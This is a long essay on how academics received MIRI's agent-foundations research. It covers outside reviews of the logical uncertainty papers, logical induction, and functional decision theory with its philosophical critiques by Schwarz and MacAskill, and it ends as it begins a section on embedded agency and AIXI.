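Soares was right that most outsiders would be unimpressed. But he thought *Inductive Coherence* was twice as likely as the HOL paper to get a good review, and the HOL paper got the better one. He had worried that some people would dismiss the HOL paper because they thought Gödel had shown its goal to be impossible. Five public outside reviews are too few to judge his percentages.

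He predicted the reviewers' reasons more accurately. He correctly expected them to say that the mathematics might not have been hard, that they didn't quite see what problem MIRI was solving, and that the online learning paper ignored obvious simplifications. But he had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if they found serious technical flaws, and he didn't foresee the trouble with Lemma 7.

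Soares predicted that a few reviewers might hate *Inductive Coherence* because of a "pet peeve", and his first example was a failure to cite the right related work. Most academics would consider that an ordinary reason to criticise a paper.

### MIRI's replies

Soares agreed with almost everything in the review that estimated the work would take a graduate student a day or two, and said that neither logical uncertainty paper was very compelling on its own. But he and Yudkowsky gave several reasons not to give the reviews too much weight.

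Soares argued that MIRI deliberately chose problems that did not suit the usual methods of computer science, since academics were less likely to work on them. He wrote that research nonprofits exist partly because such problems are "often an awkward fit for academia". He hoped some of them would prove easy once someone approached them in an unusual way.

If this explains the poor reviews, people who understood and liked MIRI's problems should have been more enthusiastic, but the reviews give some evidence that they weren't. The harsher reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was working on decisions with limited computing power and liked the general area, but thought MIRI's approach was not much use. The advisers knew MIRI's aims, and most of them were sceptical too. Soares answered that it is very hard to pass on the mathematical intuitions behind a choice of problem. He later took some of the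 blame because he had missed many misunderstandings in a summary of MIRI's views that Dewey wrote midway through the review. His explanation may well be true, but if even 100 hours of study is too little, hardly any outside review could count against MIRI.

Yudkowsky had written before the review that the ideas which eventually make AI safe would probably be very simple, so that someone who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." If one of MIRI's solutions looked hard, he took it as a sign that its researchers were still confused.

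Good ideas often look obvious afterwards, but trivial ones do too. By Yudkowsky's argument, no judgment about a result's difficulty can count against MIRI, because an easy result may contain a simple and important idea, while a hard one shows only that the problem still needs work. The argument also counts against the HOL paper, which the reviewers admired partly because so few people could have written it. A fairer test of a simple idea is whether other people find a use for it, which can take many years.

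MIRI also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If bad reviews are equally likely in both cases, so are good ones, and by Bayes' rule neither should change anyone's opinion of its progress. MIRI could not consistently dismiss the bad reviews on these grounds and then take encouragement from a good one, unless the new reviewer was better informed.

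The complaint about selection is easier to check. Soares had counted the two logical uncertainty papers as a single result because he was mainly interested in how their methods didn't fit together. He had also offered a paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein on the "grain of truth" problem, and gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review. The problem is that players who learn about each other during a game have to start by giving some probability to the strategies the others are really using, which is difficult when everyone's strategy depends on everyone else's. The paper describes a large class of strategies for which this is possible, and it appeared at a leading AI conference in 2016. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet some of the review's other criteria.

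After the review, Soares said that if he had been trying to impress people, he might also have sent a paper by Andrew Critch, another MIRI researcher, about programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains how two copies of FairBot can cooperate with each other.

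The two copies cooperate rather than wait forever for each other. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, if a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If there is a proof of it, each copy will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both copies cooperate, and they do. Critch worked out a version for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, as any real program must.

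Ten years later, people are still using both papers. Levine bases an open problem for mathematicians on Critch's theorem, although part of the problem is to establish a condition the theorem needs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs about programs of this kind. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites the grain of truth paper. Soares therefore seems to have been right that the review missed some of MIRI's better work, though he had helped choose what it covered.

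### Logical induction

The best evidence for his complaint is a result that no outsider had been allowed to review. Garrabrant, Soares, Taylor, Critch and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen released it in September 2016 as *Logical Induction*. The paper describes a computer program that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language such as arithmetic and keeps improving these probabilities.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The program prices every share each day, and the price is its probability for that statement, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems.

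Hypothetical traders look for mistakes in the prices. A trader can use any strategy that a computer could carry out in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) but can risk only a limited amount of money. The program is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it.

This condition gives the program both abilities that MIRI had studied separately. Suppose the program prices a share in some statement at 60 cents and a share in its opposite at 50 cents. A trader can sell it one of each for $1.10. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the trader will owe $1 and keep 10 cents. If the program kept making mistakes like this, the trader's profits would have no limit. So its prices must eventually become consistent with logic, as in *Inductive Coherence*.

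Or suppose the program keeps charging 30 cents a share for statements that some distant digit of pi is a 7. About one digit in ten is a 7, as far as anyone can tell, so a trader who sells many of these shares will pay out an average of about 10 cents on each and keep 20. The program therefore has to lower its price to about 10 cents, unless it finds a quick way to calculate the digits. The online learning paper was about this ability to learn from frequencies.

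A logical inductor also learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. But the condition only rules out unlimited profits, so the prices can be badly wrong for a very long time. The reviewers had complained that *Inductive Coherence* guaranteed little about any particular moment, and the same complaint applies here. Soares had already told them that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He wanted a theory of ideal reasoning that covered computations and mathematics. A program that could run at all was progress by that standard.

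Other researchers have taken up logical induction. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) proposed a related theory of how to make decisions without knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Their ideal agent keeps testing every hypothesis it can compute efficiently, and follows those whose predicted rewards it actually receives. Demski was at MIRI, and Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University, so the paper was a direct collaboration between MIRI and academics. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. Levine presents it to mathematicians as one answer to the question of what a program should believe about another program before it has a proof.

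But some academics working on very similar questions have not used it. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) asked whether a computer could calculate probabilities for all the statements of arithmetic. They proved that this is impossible if the probabilities follow the usual rules and every theorem has probability 1. A computer can at best approach such probabilities over time, with no way to calculate how close it is, and they consider this useless in practice. A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had made almost the same objection in 2016.

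Mercier and colleagues ended by looking for a computable probability function that in some sense "learns *logically*". Logical induction comes close to this, because its prices can be computed every day and can break the rules of probability until the traders correct them. Their references include philosophers who wrote about the problem in 1967, 1983 and 2021, but not *Logical Induction*. They may have known about it and decided it did not fit their definition. Critics still blame MIRI for the same kind of citation gap, though in this case academics left out MIRI's work.

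### Dewey's assessment and the later grants

Dewey published his own view of MIRI's research in 2017, after more discussions with its staff. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that it would be dangerous to build very powerful AI without understanding what it was doing. But he gave only about a 20% chance that agent foundations, if researchers developed it fully and did little other safety work, would be a major help in building safe AI. He reduced this to about 10% because he expected other safety research to provide much of the same help. He was especially hopeful about training AI to reason in ways that people approve of.

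He had two main reasons for doubt. He couldn't find a case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also thought that more AI researchers would have become enthusiastic if the work were very promising.

Dewey concluded that MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing explained only part of the lack of interest. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and thoughtfully, which he would not have expected if the style had simply put them off. Academics had also taken up other ideas that MIRI had promoted, such as how to specify what people value. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had made this a central theme of his work.

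That October, Open Philanthropy made its larger, three-year grant, which was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy was also less worried by then that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quoted the passage about the new review. A critic of MIRI had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would not be more favourable. He conceded, and the winner had him pay the money to MIRI.

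Open Philanthropy's view changed less than the grant might suggest. It and its advisers still doubted the value of MIRI's research on balance, but it now saw a better case that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Much of the change was due to one expert who admired the work, and whose review is not public.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $2.65 million in 2019 and a much larger grant in 2020. A committee set both amounts, and Open Philanthropy's view of the arguments for and against MIRI had changed little. MIRI expected the two grants to cover about 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. The funding therefore grew much faster than Open Philanthropy's confidence in MIRI's research, most of which was secret by then.

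By contrast, Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a major advance, mostly because a few philosophers who had studied it carefully had told him so. It had won few supporters among professional philosophers, but in this case he blamed social dynamics and poor communication.

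## Functional decision theory before philosophy's referees

Dewey's explanation for philosophers' lack of interest is unusually easy to check, because a philosopher who refereed the main paper on MIRI's decision theory for a journal has published his objections. Unlike some of MIRI's other research, its work on decision theory did not fall between academic subfields.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969, and they still disagree about it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses this version. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take B alone or take both. Someone who predicts such choices with 99% accuracy has already predicted yours, and put the million in B only if she expected you to take B alone. She has now left, so nothing you do will change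 what is in the boxes.

People who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both get $1,001,000 when the predictor is wrong and $1,000 when she is right, so they average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes anyway. Let p be the probability that B is full. The choice cannot affect p, so box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Defenders of CDT admit that one-boxers usually end up richer, but they hold that one-boxing is irrational even though the predictor rewards it.

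Under the main academic alternative, evidential decision theory (EDT), people should do whatever would be the best news to learn they had done. Taking one box is good news because it means B is probably full. But EDT has its own awkward case. Suppose smoking is harmless, but an artery lesion makes people love smoking and also gives most of them cancer. On the usual reading of EDT, someone who enjoys smoking should give it up, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Most philosophers think this person should smoke, since giving it up would not remove the lesion.

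### How functional decision theory works

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one rule under which people would take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Their functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. An agent following FDT chooses the output that would have the best results, taking into account its effects wherever anyone computes or predicts it.

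They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both work out 6288 + 1048 and display 7336. The calculators agree because they are doing the same sum, not because one affects the other. If a predictor works by modelling your reasoning, her prediction and your choice are related in much the same way. A lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so the agent can ignore it when deciding whether to smoke.

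In symbols, the two theories differ in only one place:

CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a))

FDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V) is the expected value of the outcome. P stands for the agent's beliefs, G for a map of what depends on what, and x for what the agent has observed. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation and means setting one item on the map to a chosen value, changing everything that depends on it, and leaving the rest alone. When a follower of CDT sets the act to "one box", the prediction doesn't change. When a follower of FDT sets the function's output to "one box", the act and the prediction both change, so B becomes 99% likely to be full. She therefore expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, and takes one.

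The same reasoning applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact psychological twin. In the paper's version, two followers of CDT betray each other and get $1,000 each, while two followers of FDT cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

### Two transparent boxes

Now suppose box B is transparent too, and the predictor fills it only if she expects you to leave box A behind when you see that both are full. You see the million in B. Should you leave the $1,000 in A?

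Most decision theorists think you should take both boxes. You can see that they hold $1,001,000 together and that B alone holds $1,000,000, so you know what each choice would get you. Even a follower of EDT takes both, because once you have seen the million, taking the $1,000 as well is no evidence that the million is missing.

A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000. She asks what her function should output when she sees two full boxes. If it outputs "one box", there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresees this and she gets $1,000,000. In the remaining 1% of cases, she finds B empty and takes both boxes for $1,000, so her expected payoff is $990,010. If the function outputs "both", she can expect only $11,000. Although she can see that B is full, she reasons that it would probably have been empty if she were going to take both.

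To make this seem less strange, Yudkowsky and Soares point to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if you promise to pay her $1,000 when you arrive. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy. You would gain nothing by paying once you were in town, so a follower of CDT would not pay, cannot promise sincerely, and dies in the desert. Many people think it is rational to pay but would still take both transparent boxes, although the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to how the choice is described. That may be right, but the driver has also saved your life, and people who pay may just care about keeping their word.

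FDT's answer to blackmail is harder to accept. Suppose a blackmailer can cause you $1,000,000 of damage and demands $1,000 not to. Carrying out the threat would also hurt her, so she threatens only people she expects to pay. A follower of FDT refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, because people who refuse seldom get such letters. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs an average of $900, less than the $1,000 she demands.

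### The referee's report

The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz published most of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory paper in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, which readers were discussing by January 2019. He doesn't normally publish his reports, but made an exception because the two were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why philosophers had not taken up their theory. He admired many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts, but had always struggled with the ones on decision theory.

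He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions. But the paper had already gone through one round of revision and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. He found this understandable, since highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. But he thought a few more rounds of revision could probably have made the paper publishable.

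He thought a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. In his opinion, this one made a significant point but failed the other three tests. He judged the paper separately from FDT itself, whose advice in the blackmail and transparent-box cases he called "insane". He admitted that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises, and said that published papers rarely convinced him either.

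Schwarz's first complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares switched between asking what would happen if the agent took one box and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Suppose B is an ordinary, empty box. In normal English, you would get nothing if you took only B. But if FDT had recommended taking one box, the predictor would probably have filled it. The two questions are entirely different in the blackmail case, because refusing looks good only when the agent imagines never getting the letter, and then she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz advised them to drop every claim about what would happen if the agent acted differently and to talk only about FDT's output.

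That led to his deepest objection, which concerned supposing a mathematical falsehood. What a function outputs for a given input is as fixed as the answer to a sum. If FDT's output is "one box", an agent who considers taking both has to suppose something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 = 3159. Schwarz saw several difficulties with this:

- In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. Mathematicians use this when they prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. By the same logic, if FDT recommended two boxes, then B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.
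- The agent presumably still believes basic arithmetic while she supposes this. But arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so her probabilities break the usual rules. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that FDT could use a theorem by James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, which derives the goal of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs. The theorem assumes that the probabilities obey those rules.
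- Nobody has explained what else would change. If the function gave a different answer to this problem, it might also give different answers to others. The agent could then end up choosing an act here because of the benefits of some other act elsewhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged the problem, calling it FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, and assumed that the agent already has the map G. They also argued that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its being false may well be impossible. The comparison is limited, because a mathematician with an open conjecture does not know whether it is true, while the ideal agent in the paper is almost certain that she will take one box and still has to consider what would follow if her function gave a different output. Pearl had also explained how to learn a causal map from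 observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no such method for a logical map.

Schwarz wondered why the agent could not instead suppose something possible, such as being the kind of person who takes both boxes. The paper discusses a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. It rejects this because the predictor has modelled the function she really uses, so she would still have to imagine that function giving a different answer. This reply is not obviously right, because if she had been a different kind of agent, the predictor would presumably have modelled that agent.

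He also called the paper's criticisms of CDT and EDT "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". For example, the paper says that under EDT, someone who is certain of doing something must do it. Schwarz guessed that this claim relied on assigning an undefined value to any option with zero probability, and then treating any number as greater than an undefined value. He could not see why anyone would accept the second step.

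The online version also contains arithmetic errors. In one place it values one-boxing at $999,000 instead of $990,000. In another, the agent pays a blackmailer who errs 0.011% of the time, although under the paper's own payoffs the agent should refuse until the error rate reaches 0.1%. These mistakes are small, but they make the complaint about accuracy easier to believe.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Yudkowsky and Soares defended FDT mainly by arguing that people who follow it end up with more of what they want. Schwarz replied that this depends on whom one compares. Among people who already have the blackmail letter or can already see the million, followers of CDT do better. Over a whole life, followers of FDT get fewer letters and see more full boxes, and Schwarz accepted that purely selfish people in a world like ours might do better with FDT. But he argued that a follower of CDT who was proud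 enough to ruin a blackmailer would also get few letters, and that one who cared about her twin as much as herself would cooperate. Defenders of FDT object that he has changed the problem by changing what the people in it want.

Years later, Schwarz added a counterexample he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, a post published by April 2023. The boxes look the same as in the original problem, with $1,000 in the transparent one, but a demon has tried to find out what you would do in the original problem. She has left the opaque box empty if you would take one box there, and put $1 million in it if you would take both.

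Everyone, including followers of FDT, should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. But a person who would take one box in the original problem leaves with $1,000, and a person who would take both leaves with $1,001,000. Schwarz thought the demon in this problem no more far-fetched than the one in the original, and saw no reason to expect people to meet one more often than the other.

The 2017 paper had already ruled out such cases as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and say that any theory can do badly if people can be punished in one problem for their choices in another. They claim only that FDT seems to do best in "fair" problems, where the result depends on the agent's behaviour in that problem.

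Schwarz sees no difference in fairness, since each demon rewards people for a disposition. There is a difference, because in the original problem being ready to take one box now goes with getting the million, while in Newcomb's Revenge nothing you are ready to do now makes a difference to the demon. But a follower of CDT will answer that the original million is also in place, or missing, before she chooses. The two sides disagree about whether the result "depends on" her behaviour, so a definition of fairness that uses those words can't settle the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares also conceded that they had no formal definition of fairness.

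One of Schwarz's readers made the more practical point that people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, which is a bit like Newcomb's problem, and hardly anybody rewards a stranger for being the sort who would cheat. Schwarz doubted that real cases are so similar, because most people already care about honesty and about each other. The reader's point is a decent argument for becoming trustworthy in the world we live in, but it doesn't establish the paper's claim that FDT does best in every fair problem.

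### MacAskill and the bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) brought a second philosopher's objections to LessWrong. Carl Shulman had suggested that MacAskill write something quickly to help explain why rationalists took FDT so seriously and academic decision theorists did not. MacAskill apologised for the missing references and said he was not much of a decision theorist.

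His best-known example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did or predict you again.

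MacAskill thinks you should obviously pay the $100. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. A follower of FDT takes the left box and burns. She reasons that if her function's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left out the bomb. Viewed in advance, a policy of taking the right box costs about $100, while a policy of taking the left one carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of a horrible death. The second policy is cheaper unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶.

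His other objections might trouble even a reader who favours taking one box. A predictor could work without modelling anyone's reasoning, knowing only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. That is a statistical link, like the one between smoking and the lesion, so a follower of FDT would take both boxes. But people who favour one-boxing never seemed to care how the predictor made her predictions. One could also turn a lesion into a predictor through many tiny steps, and FDT's advice would suddenly change at one of them.

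It is also unclear when two things are running the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours shows one. If the sign means "negative" there too, the calculator computes something different. If it means "positive", the calculator does the same sums in another notation. He thinks nothing about the machine itself determines which reading is correct. If he is right, nothing determines whether a predictor has run your algorithm. Defenders answer that the notation doesn't matter as long as knowing one output lets you work out the other. This answer works quite well for the calculators, but less well for a predictor who models someone only roughly.

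Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied that FDT was partly vague on purpose, because it was an umbrella term for a family of theories. He preferred to defend updateless decision theory (UDT), an older and more definite member of that family. UDT recommends the policy with the highest expected value given the agent's beliefs before she observes anything. By that standard, taking the left box is correct. He added that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how people get into it. In MacAskill's story, nearly everyone with a policy of taking the left box finds no bomb there, and Demski thought these people should count.

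MacAskill had seen an earlier version of this answer and offered a counterexample. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches, but after tasting both you know you prefer hummus. Surely you should not choose avocado because of your old beliefs. Demski replied that a policy can take new information into account, and that even judged by the old beliefs, the best policy is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer. This seems to answer the sandwich example, but it doesn't resolve the bomb case, because MacAskill wants advice for a person who knows the bomb is there, and Demski is evaluating a policy for someone who doesn't know yet. Demski also acknowledged that UDT, in the simple form he was defending, did not cover logical uncertainty, so MacAskill's questions about algorithms remained open.

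Another commenter found the story ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person saw no bomb, a real person who sees one can tell that she is not in the simulation, and under UDT she should take the right box.

### What philosophers had already proposed

Philosophers had been trying for decades to connect rational choice with success. Schwarz groups FDT with theories by Christopher Meacham and Justin Fisher, and mentions related work by Wolfgang Spohn and Edward McClennen. In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Greene traces the idea to David Gauthier in the 1980s.

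| Theory | Main idea | Does the FDT paper cite it? | What FDT changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier, *Morals by Agreement* (1986) | A disposition is rational if its holder can expect to do at least as well as with any other | No, only a 1994 article by Gauthier | Evaluates the output of a function that other people may also compute or predict |
| McClennen, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) | It can be rational to stick to a plan even when breaking it would now pay | No | Needs no earlier plan |
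| Meacham's cohesive theory (2010) | Do what you would have bound yourself to do beforehand | Yes | Adds an account of why copies and predictions go together |
| Spohn's one-boxing version of CDT (2011) | Even causal decision theorists should take one box | Yes | Lets logical links count as well as causal ones |
| Fisher's disposition-based theory (undated manuscript) | Judge an act by whether agents who do well are disposed to do it | No | Evaluates a function's output instead of one person's disposition |

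In his report, Schwarz complained that FDT closely resembled Fisher's theory and Gauthier's book and that the paper mentioned neither. The online version still mentions neither. It lists Gauthier's article, Meacham and Spohn in one sentence about similar ideas, but that sentence does not explain what is new in FDT, which is what Schwarz had asked for. McClennen appears in the references only as an editor of someone else's work.

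The paper credits the case with two transparent boxes to a 2006 book by Gary Drescher. Greene points out that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in an essay first published in 1978, had already discussed a version in which the subject learns what is in the opaque box before choosing. This is another gap, and it is harder to excuse because Yudkowsky and Soares cite that essay several times for other points.

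MIRI had less earlier philosophy to draw on than the table suggests. FDT grew out of Dai's updateless theory, which he posted on LessWrong in 2009, and Yudkowsky's timeless theory of 2010. Meacham's paper appeared in 2010 and Spohn's a year later, so neither could have been standard reading when the community began. Fisher's manuscript seems never to have appeared in a journal. But Gauthier and McClennen wrote earlier, and anyone looking for philosophers who had linked rationality to success would have found them.

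So the general idea of judging choices by the disposition or policy behind them was a rediscovery, or at least old. The newer part is the mathematical function, which lets one rule cover twins, predictors and distant calculators without any earlier promise or plan. But one of Schwarz's readers recalled a forerunner even of this, a 1991 article in which John Leslie argued that if you have a perfect clone, you ensure that the clone kills a bird by killing one yourself. Leslie called this "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem. The FDT paper does not cite him, but he was apparently obscure enough that a professional referee did not mention him either.

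This makes the charge of reinvention only partly fair. Yudkowsky and Soares could have presented FDT as an improvement on Gauthier or Meacham and focused on the differences. But the most damaging objection was to the most original part of the paper, which asks the reader to suppose that a function has a different output. Knowing the older theories better would not have told Yudkowsky and Soares how to do this, because those theories mostly don't require it.

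### A paper that a journal accepted

Soares had more success with a professional philosopher as his co-author. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) also defended FDT, and *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted it. MIRI's staff announced the acceptance in the *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) and added that the journal had once come second in a vote on the quality of philosophy journals.

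The title refers to a case by Gibbard and Harper. You are in Damascus when Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you value your life at $1,000. Yesterday Death predicted where you will be tomorrow, and he must go there whatever you decide. His predictions are perfect.

A follower of CDT cannot settle on a plan. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will stay. Then Death will probably be in Damascus, so staying is worth only $100 to her and fleeing is worth $899. She starts to favour Aleppo, which makes it more likely that Death will be there, and Damascus begins to look better. In Joyce's version of CDT, she keeps adjusting until the options are equally good, which happens when she is 50.05% sure of staying. She may then do either, but if she flees, she pays $1 and still dies in Aleppo.

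Arif Ahmed, a Cambridge philosopher who defends EDT, had made the case harder for CDT by adding a coin so random that even Death can't predict it. Half the people who let the coin decide will survive. But a follower of CDT treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she already acts as if she had an even chance of surviving and won't pay a dollar for the coin. A follower of FDT knows that Death will be wherever she chooses to go, so she pays for the coin if it's available and otherwise stays where she is and saves her dollar.

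*Cheating Death in Damascus* argues for less than the rejected paper and goes more slowly. It starts from unstable cases, where Levinstein and Soares expected readers' intuitions to agree more than they do about Newcomb's problem. It works through Joyce's calculation step by step and notes where another causal decision theorist, Frank Arntzenius, disagrees with him. It also includes a case that critics might use against FDT. Levinstein and Soares say early on that a full version of FDT would need an account of logically impossible suppositions and of when two algorithms are similar, and they leave both to future work.

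So the journal accepted a paper with the same gap in the theory and the same brief acknowledgement of Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier in its introduction. This supports Schwarz's statement that the editors rejected the earlier paper mainly because it was not clear or accurate enough, not because its authors were outsiders. The journal manuscript also replaces the references to Dai and Yudkowsky with "citations redacted", presumably to keep referees from learning who wrote it, though anyone could have found the workshop version online.

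The comparison is limited because different referees read the papers and nobody has published the reports on the second one. Levinstein may have helped by writing more clearly, by knowing which opponents to answer, or by persuading Soares to claim less. People learn to do all of these in graduate school. For this part of MIRI's work, lack of training seems to explain the trouble with journals better than lack of interest among academics does. Dewey was probably right about poor communication, but the referee's report gives little support to his point about social dynamics.

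### Attempts to explain the impasse

Philosophers have continued to discuss these ideas, though few have accepted FDT. Greene's chapter is among the most sympathetic, and treats FDT as an improved version of Meacham's theory. Greene compares decision theorists to scientists who must choose what to vary in an experiment. If they vary only the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more. If they vary the theory that people follow and let the predictor respond, those who follow a one-boxing theory usually get $1 million. On this view, the two sides agree about the result of each experiment but disagree about which one tests rationality.

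Greene prefers to test theories because it would be odd if rationality held people back once differences in luck, knowledge and ability were removed. Greene also excludes cases that reward people for holding a particular theory. Read literally, this rule still allows Newcomb's Revenge, which FDT's defenders consider unfair, because the demon looks at what people would choose and not at their reasons.

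MacAskill had made a similar distinction between the standard that makes an act right and the procedure a person should use to choose acts. A chess player wins by checkmate, but plays better by following rules such as not moving the queen too early. MacAskill thought CDT could be the standard for judging everything, including acts, habits and characters. It might then be rational to become someone who cooperates, although each act of cooperation would still be irrational. The best kind of person to become would depend on the circumstances. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, he would hope that his child followed another theory.

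In 2026 a member of the community suggested that LessWrong's decision theory was really a theory of commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that if you could bind yourself in advance to refuse blackmail, you should. If you make a single commitment now to do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to in any situation you may later face, you will act almost exactly like a follower of FDT. You don't have to claim that refusing to pay is rational when the blackmail letter arrives, or that you can influence a prediction somebody made years ago.

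This comes surprisingly close to Schwarz's position. He accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational person who expected Newcomb's problem would bind herself to take one box, and would then carry out the plan mechanically, without making a decision. But he rejected a general commitment covering problems she had not been warned about, because she might just as well meet Newcomb's Revenge. The case for the commitment reading therefore still depends on which kind of demon is more common. The reading also gives up something that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted, since they had offered FDT as the correct account of rational choice and had criticised causal decision theorists for calling it rational to act against one's own earlier plans.

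*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) tries to find the exact point where people start to disagree. It describes four problems, each a little closer to Newcomb's. In the first, a lesion affects whether people want to smoke, and nearly everyone agrees that they should. In the second, the lesion affects the rule they use to make decisions. In the third, a predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, and the fourth is the standard Newcomb problem. The paper suggests concentrating on the second, which is simpler than the last two, and argues that a follower of FDT should smoke there too. It describes FDT as an interesting alternative to CDT and EDT, but argues that if the usual taunt against two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?", has any force against CDT in the paper's concrete version of Newcomb's problem, it has just as much against FDT.

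## Embedded agency and earlier work on situated and embodied minds

Functional decision theory requires an agent to have a map of every place in the world where her decision function appears, and Yudkowsky and Soares assumed that she already has one. Two of their colleagues at MIRI, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, asked how an agent who is part of the world could make such a map. They published their answer, mostly a list of unsolved problems, as illustrated forum posts in autumn 2018, and the paper *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) followed in February. MIRI (2018) called the posts its new core introduction to agent foundations.

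Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it, with no sharp boundary between agent and world. Psychologists, anthropologists, roboticists and philosophers had been writing about such agents, mostly human ones, since the 1950s. Demski and Garrabrant's paper "Embedded Agency" cites none of the best-known work in that tradition.

### Alexei, Emmy and AIXI

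Demski and Garrabrant begin with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, since nothing in the game can affect it.

"Embedded Agency" describes Emmy, an agent who is part of the world she acts in. She is smaller than the world, so she can't hold a full model of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so the world can change her and she can change herself. Her choice is also an event in the world, so it is unclear what she is doing when she compares it with choices she won't make.

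Alexei has an exact mathematical version in AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats this at every step. It predicts by Solomonoff induction, which favours shorter programs, and chooses, roughly, the action a with the highest value of:

Σ 2^(−length(e)) × V(e, a)

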